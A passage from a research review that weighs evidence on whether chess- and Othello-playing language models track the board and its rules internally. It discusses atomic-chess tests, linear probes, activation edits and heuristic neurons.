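Good play in a variant requires more than knowing its rules. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan ran tournaments in seven chess variants between programs that gave different weights to 11 strategic features, then calculated how much each feature contributed to success. Six of the features helped in some variants and hurt in others. The most important feature differed in five of the seven variants.

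A model that has learned the explosion rule perfectly may therefore still evaluate atomic positions poorly. A strong chess player who has just learned the rule could easily make the same kind of mistake by answering 1. Nf3 with the natural 1... d5. That reply is sound in ordinary chess, but in atomic chess it loses by force to 2. Ne5, which threatens to capture on f7 and blow up the king.

The results without filtering suggest that weak atomic strategy is not the whole explanation. If it were, the models should have lost noticeably more than in ordinary chess on most kinds of position. Instead, the difference became clear when Co and Konuganti selected positions where moves that are good in ordinary chess are blunders in atomic chess, as one would expect if the models tended to play such moves.

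However, the selection of positions could produce part of the gap without any such pull. Every selected position contains at least one move that is disastrous in atomic chess, but not necessarily one that is equally bad in ordinary chess. A player with no habits from either game might therefore also lose more in atomic chess. Measuring the average loss from random legal moves under both sets of rules would show how much of the gap comes from the positions.

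The models' wrong moves would provide more direct evidence. In the example position, moving the pawn from h2 to h3 loses to the same bishop capture as taking the queen does. Both moves therefore reduce the winning chances equally, but only taking the queen suggests a habit from ordinary chess. Habit would be the likely cause if the models' errors were mostly the best moves of ordinary chess, and weak calculation would be more likely if the errors were spread over many moves.

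Co and Konuganti interpret the gap as evidence of "policy-level memorisation", meaning that the models have memorised a way of choosing moves that suits ordinary chess, rather than particular positions or games. Habit plausibly explains much of the gap, but it need not come from memorisation. A network with an exact model of the ordinary rules, and good judgement based on them, could be just as hard to redirect. The atomic results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models represent ordinary chess through local patterns or through a model of the rules.

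The partial success is also hard to interpret because atomic chess has existed since the 1990s, and people play millions of games of it on Lichess each year. The models' training text probably included its rules and some advice on how to play it. A description of exploding captures might trigger what the models learned from that text, so they would not have to work out the consequences from the rule alone. Wu and colleagues raise the same concern about their own tasks, since nobody can be certain how rarely a changed condition occurs in the training text.

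An invented rule would reduce this problem. For example, a capture could remove only the pieces directly to the left and right of the captured piece. For each position, a tester could ask the model what remains on the board after a given capture, which moves are legal, and which move is best. Errors on the first question would suggest that the model can't apply the rule even once. If it answered that question correctly but listed illegal moves, it would have trouble combining the new rule with the old ones. If only its choice of move were poor, the cause would be strategy or habit.

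## What probes and edits of the network's internal board add

The tests so far judge a model by its moves, but the same legal move can come from a model of the rules or from a local pattern that happens to work. Researchers have therefore also examined networks' activations to find out whether a move-list model computes where the pieces stand, and whether it uses that information to choose its moves.

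### Reading the board from the activations

Karvonen trained linear probes to identify what stands on each square from Chess-GPT's activations. There are 13 possibilities: one of six kinds of piece in either colour, or nothing. For square i and layer l, the probe computes

Pᵢₗ = softmax(Aₗ · Wᵢₗ)

Here Aₗ is the list of 512 activations after layer l, and Wᵢₗ is a 512 × 13 table of weights learned from example positions. Multiplying them gives 13 scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. Reading a whole board takes 64 such probes.

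A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can't follow a game from the move list by itself. If it finds the pieces, the network must have already computed most of what is needed to locate them. But a probe can also score well by guessing that squares are empty or that pieces stand in their usual places, so Karvonen trained the same kind of probe on networks with random weights as a control.

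The trained networks had learned to track the pieces. In 10,000 new games, the best probe identified 99.6 percent of squares correctly for the larger trained network and 74.7 percent for its untrained counterpart. For the smaller network, the figures were 99.1 and 75.0 percent.

Empty squares inflate these percentages. Balogh and Jelasity's probe of their Lichess model was right on 97.0 percent of all squares, but on only 91.8 percent of those that held a piece or where the probe predicted one. For their model trained on 500,000 random games, the figures were 84.2 and 60.1 percent. The probes became worse at finding pieces late in the game, but their overall accuracy stayed high because more squares were empty.

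Karvonen's probes are accurate on pieces as well as empty squares. Each kind of piece has an F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most pieces of that kind and rarely reports one where there is none. The scores were at least 0.98 for every kind of piece in the larger trained network, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 in the untrained one. But even 99.6 percent accuracy means about one wrong square in every four positions (64 × 0.004 ≈ 0.26), and one misplaced piece can cause an illegal move.

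Some general-purpose language models also represent chess positions internally. In *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026), probes read facts about a position from the activations of a Qwen model given the moves in PGN. They worked much less well on a Mistral model, but still far better than chance.

A network may contain information that it never uses. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes probes that perfectly separated a game's legal boards from boards that play could never reach, partly because the numbers of pieces differed. Yet the models proposed moves on the unreachable boards as usual. This was not a failure, since nobody had trained them to reject such boards, but it shows why a successful probe cannot establish what produces the moves.

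### Erasing a piece

To test whether Chess-GPT uses its internal board, Karvonen changed that board and checked whether the moves changed to match. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2. Karvonen then subtracted αp from the network's activations, where p is the probe's list of weights for that piece on that square and α sets the strength of the edit, but left the move list unchanged. The network then produced five moves, which Karvonen checked against both the real board and a board without the piece.

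| Network | Real board, no edit | Real board, after edit | Altered board, no edit | Altered board, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 99.9 | 85.4 | 40.5 | 92.0 |
| 25 million parameters | 99.8 | 81.8 | 41.0 | 90.4 |

The table gives the percentage of legal moves. Without the edit, only 40.5 percent of the larger network's moves were legal on the altered board, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92.0 percent.

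Most of this increase could occur even if the edit only stopped the network from moving the pawn on c2, because nearly all of its other moves would be legal on both boards. Moves that are legal only if the pawn is gone, such as moving a queen from d3 to c2, show that the network treated the square as empty at least some of the time. After the edit, 92.0 percent of the larger network's moves were legal on the altered board and 85.4 percent on the real one, so at least 6.6 percent were legal only on the altered board. Without the edit, just 0.1 percent of its moves were illegal on the real board.

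The edit is also an out-of-distribution test, because no training game could have produced a move list that implies a pawn on c2 together with activations that imply there is none. A table of move sequences would give the same answer as before, because the sequence has not changed. The network can make moves that fit the altered board only by computing them from its internal board.

The 8 percent of moves that were still illegal are weak evidence that the network misapplies the rules, because the edit is imprecise. In Karvonen's example, erasing the pawn on c2 also made the other pawns less distinct to the probe. When Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each move, at least one led to a legal move about 98 percent of the time. That figure is an upper limit, since no single strength had to work for every move.

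*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) reports similar results for a 12-layer network trained on 94 million Lichess games. Erasing a piece from the network's internal board raised the probability it gave to legal continuations on the altered board from 41 to 89 percent. As a control, adding random numbers of the same overall size to the activations left the network's first choice unchanged 98.75 percent of the time, compared with 0.05 percent for the probe-based edits.

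Davis and colleagues also give an example in which the edit leaves the piece that the network was about to move in place. After e2e4 d7d5, the network gave 75.8 percent of its probability to capturing the d5 pawn with the e4 pawn. They edited the activations to put Black's pawns on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, which leaves White's e4 pawn with no legal move. The network almost entirely stopped moving that pawn and gave 76 percent of its probability to moving the d2 pawn.

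Although this is only one example, the simpler explanation cannot account for it, because the edit changed only Black's pawns. The network must have used their positions to decide whether White's pawn could move. A local pattern involving d5, e5 and f5 would be enough for that decision, so the example is evidence of an internal board but not of a full model of the rules.

### Do the moves depend on the board that the probe reads?

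Balogh and Jelasity conclude, to the contrary, that the boards their probes extracted had "no causal role" in the predictions of most of their models. They have three main pieces of evidence.

The first compares gradients, the directions in which a small change to the activations would increase a loss fastest. The gradients of the probe's loss and the move predictor's loss were almost perpendicular, although one might expect them to be related if the network chose its moves using the board that the probe reads. The average cosine of the angle between them was at most 0.034 in all 24 models, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two random directions in a space of 768 activations typically have a cosine of about ±0.03.

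However, the gradients might be nearly perpendicular even in a layer where the board strongly affects the network's moves. The gradient for the next move depends largely on which of several reasonable moves the player chose, while the gradient for the probe depends on the squares where the probe's predictions are uncertain, so there is little reason for the two to point the same way.

The second piece of evidence comes from the opponent that tries to mislead the probe. Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the board the probe read. For models trained on ordinary next-move prediction, only 14 to 39 percent would have been. (Their text describes these percentages the other way round, but the table's caption supports this reading, and only this reading fits their argument.) Most of the illegal moves were therefore also illegal on the probe's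 board, so the probe's mistakes cannot explain them.

Balogh and Jelasity trained some models together with a probe, so that the network was also rewarded for making the board readable. For the Lichess model, this raised the probe's accuracy on occupied squares from 91.8 to 99.99 percent. But the model's legal-move rate in unseen games hardly changed, from 99.85 to 99.83 percent.

All these probes read the activations after the last layer. The only step left is to turn those activations into probabilities for the next symbol, so if the model uses the board to find legal moves, it must do so earlier. The probes may therefore be reading a copy of the board that no longer affects the move.

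Karvonen's edits to single layers of the smaller network support this explanation. The table shows the percentage of moves that were legal on the altered board. Without an edit, 41.0 percent were legal.

| Layer edited | Legal moves (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

Editing the fifth layer worked almost as well as editing several layers together, while editing the last layer had practically no effect. If Karvonen had edited only the last layer, the internal board would have seemed irrelevant to the model's moves.

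Davis and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that has as many layers and activations as Balogh and Jelasity's models and splits moves into squares the same way. Their probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8 and almost as accurate at layer 12, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. They suggest that early edits fail because the network has not yet computed the board, and that late edits fail because the network has already used it.

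The two sets of results are largely compatible. The edits show that the middle layers use an internal board, and Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest that the copy in the last layer has little influence. They would need to repeat their measurements on the middle layers to test their broader conclusion.

The jointly trained Lichess model makes illegal moves even though its last layer contains an almost perfect board in ordinary games. This suggests that at least some errors occur because the network fails to use information it has, not because it has lost track of a piece entirely. It may apply a rule incorrectly, or it may finish working out the board only after the layers that choose the move.

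### Different move orders, same position

If a network finds legal moves from an internal board, it should represent the same board similarly regardless of which moves led to it. Davis and colleagues tested this by collecting boards reached by at least ten different move sequences. They compared the activations after these sequences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation vectors point in the same direction.

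Pairs of move sequences that led to the same board had more similar activations than random pairs did. The difference in average similarity was 0.04 before the first layer, 0.40 at layer 4 and 0.70 at layer 12. Davis and colleagues conclude that the network's representation is path-independent, meaning it depends on the position and not on the moves that led there.

The test supports a weaker conclusion, because a network that only kept a rough record of which moves had occurred would also produce more similar activations for sequences that reach the same board than for random pairs. Sequences that reach the same board usually share many moves and have similar lengths, while random pairs may have little in common. A stricter control would compare sequences that share nearly all their moves but end on different boards.

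Complete path independence would be undesirable, because a network needs the earlier moves to infer castling rights and estimate the players' skill. *Mixture of Masters* reports that chess language models rely on the course of the game, not just the current position. This need not make them worse at following the rules, as long as the history affects only which legal move they choose.

### Many local rules in Othello

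A network that uses an internal board may still rely on local patterns to get from that board to the legal moves. Researchers have studied this step most closely in Othello. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work found that Othello networks first update an internal board and then use it to predict legal moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues looked for the computations behind both steps in a network trained on random games.

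Researchers found that the network probably updates its board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. One rule applies when a player places a disc on A4 with discs already on B4 and C4. It shifts the network's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. This shift is wrong in some positions, and later layers then have to correct it.

For the second step, Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 arrangements of discs along a line that make a move legal, then looked for neurons (the network's individual computing units) that detect them. In three of the eight layers, they found neurons that detected 75 percent of the arrangements almost without error. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers made the corresponding moves slightly less likely on average. In the last layer, the activity of similar neurons instead made legal moves less likely, perhaps evening out the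 probabilities.

Other neurons responded mainly to the move number. This helps the network because corner squares, for example, cannot be legal in the first few moves and become more likely to be legal later. But the move number is not part of Othello's rules, so a network that relied heavily on such neurons could make mistakes in games that develop unusually fast or slowly.

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network has learned a "bag of independent heuristics", although they cannot rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* objected that the distinction may be less clear than it seems. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If it performed them all at once, as a transformer layer does, an observer could easily mistake it for a collection of unrelated rules.

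The objection is convincing for the second step. A network that detected all 1,036 arrangements without error, and knew which squares were empty, would identify every legal move, which would count as a model of the game's rules. The objection is less convincing for the first step, where some of the network's own rules give wrong answers that others must correct. The network can be very reliable on the kinds of board it has trained on, but the corrections may fail on unfamiliar ones.

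Another Othello experiment suggests that a network can represent the board separately from the rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two versions of the game at once. In one pair, trapped discs change colour in the first version but disappear from the board in the second. The researchers trained a probe on one version and used it to edit the network's board in the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits using a probe trained on that other version, so the network seems to use largely the same internal board for both.

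Some openings are possible in both versions but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues could control which rules the network applied after such an opening by changing activations in its middle layers. This does not show that a network can apply a new rule, because this one had trained on 20 million games of each version.

### Internal boards in unfamiliar games

The most direct way to connect this evidence with out-of-distribution play would be to run board probes on a move-predicting chess network after random openings. No published study seems to have done this. Karvonen applied a probe to games that began with random openings, but only to estimate the players' skill.

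In the closest chess experiment, Walker and Lyons trained networks to output the position directly. On full-length random games, their largest transformer predicted 99.33 percent of individual details correctly, such as the contents of a square or a castling right. But it got every detail correct in only 72.93 percent of positions. It got every position entirely correct in only 4.87 percent of random games, compared with 99.61 percent of human games. A probe could therefore have very high accuracy per square in unfamiliar games even if the network's board was often incorrect.

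The edits by Davis and colleagues also worked less well where training data was scarce. They were least successful at removing black queens from White's back rank, particularly from a1. Davis and colleagues suggest this is because black pawns promote there and the network had trouble with promotions, which are rare in its training games. Most of the network's illegal moves came immediately after a promotion.

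Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied how an Othello network responded to illegal moves, which never occurred in its training games. Linear probes on the network's activations could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, failed to trap a disc or would have been legal only for the other player. A simpler detector, which needed no examples of illegal moves, measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

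The detector may be responding to how unlikely a move is, rather than to whether it breaks a rule. The network trained on random games, in which all legal moves are equally likely, so the only very unlikely moves are illegal ones. In a chess network trained on human games, a tester could separate these explanations by comparing the detector's response to illegal moves with its response to legal moves that people almost never play.

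Balogh and Jelasity's joint training results are a further hint that tracking the board matters more in unfamiliar games. After 60 random moves, the Lichess model trained with a probe failed in 34.3 percent of games against a random opponent, while the ordinary version failed in 49.5 percent. After familiar openings, joint training changed the failure rate of models trained on next-move prediction by at most about three percentage points, sometimes for the worse. The improvement after random moves comes from a single pair of models, and the failures include wrongly predicted endings as well as illegal moves. Probing the middle layers of both models just before each illegal move would help show whether the jointly trained model does better because it loses track of fewer pieces.
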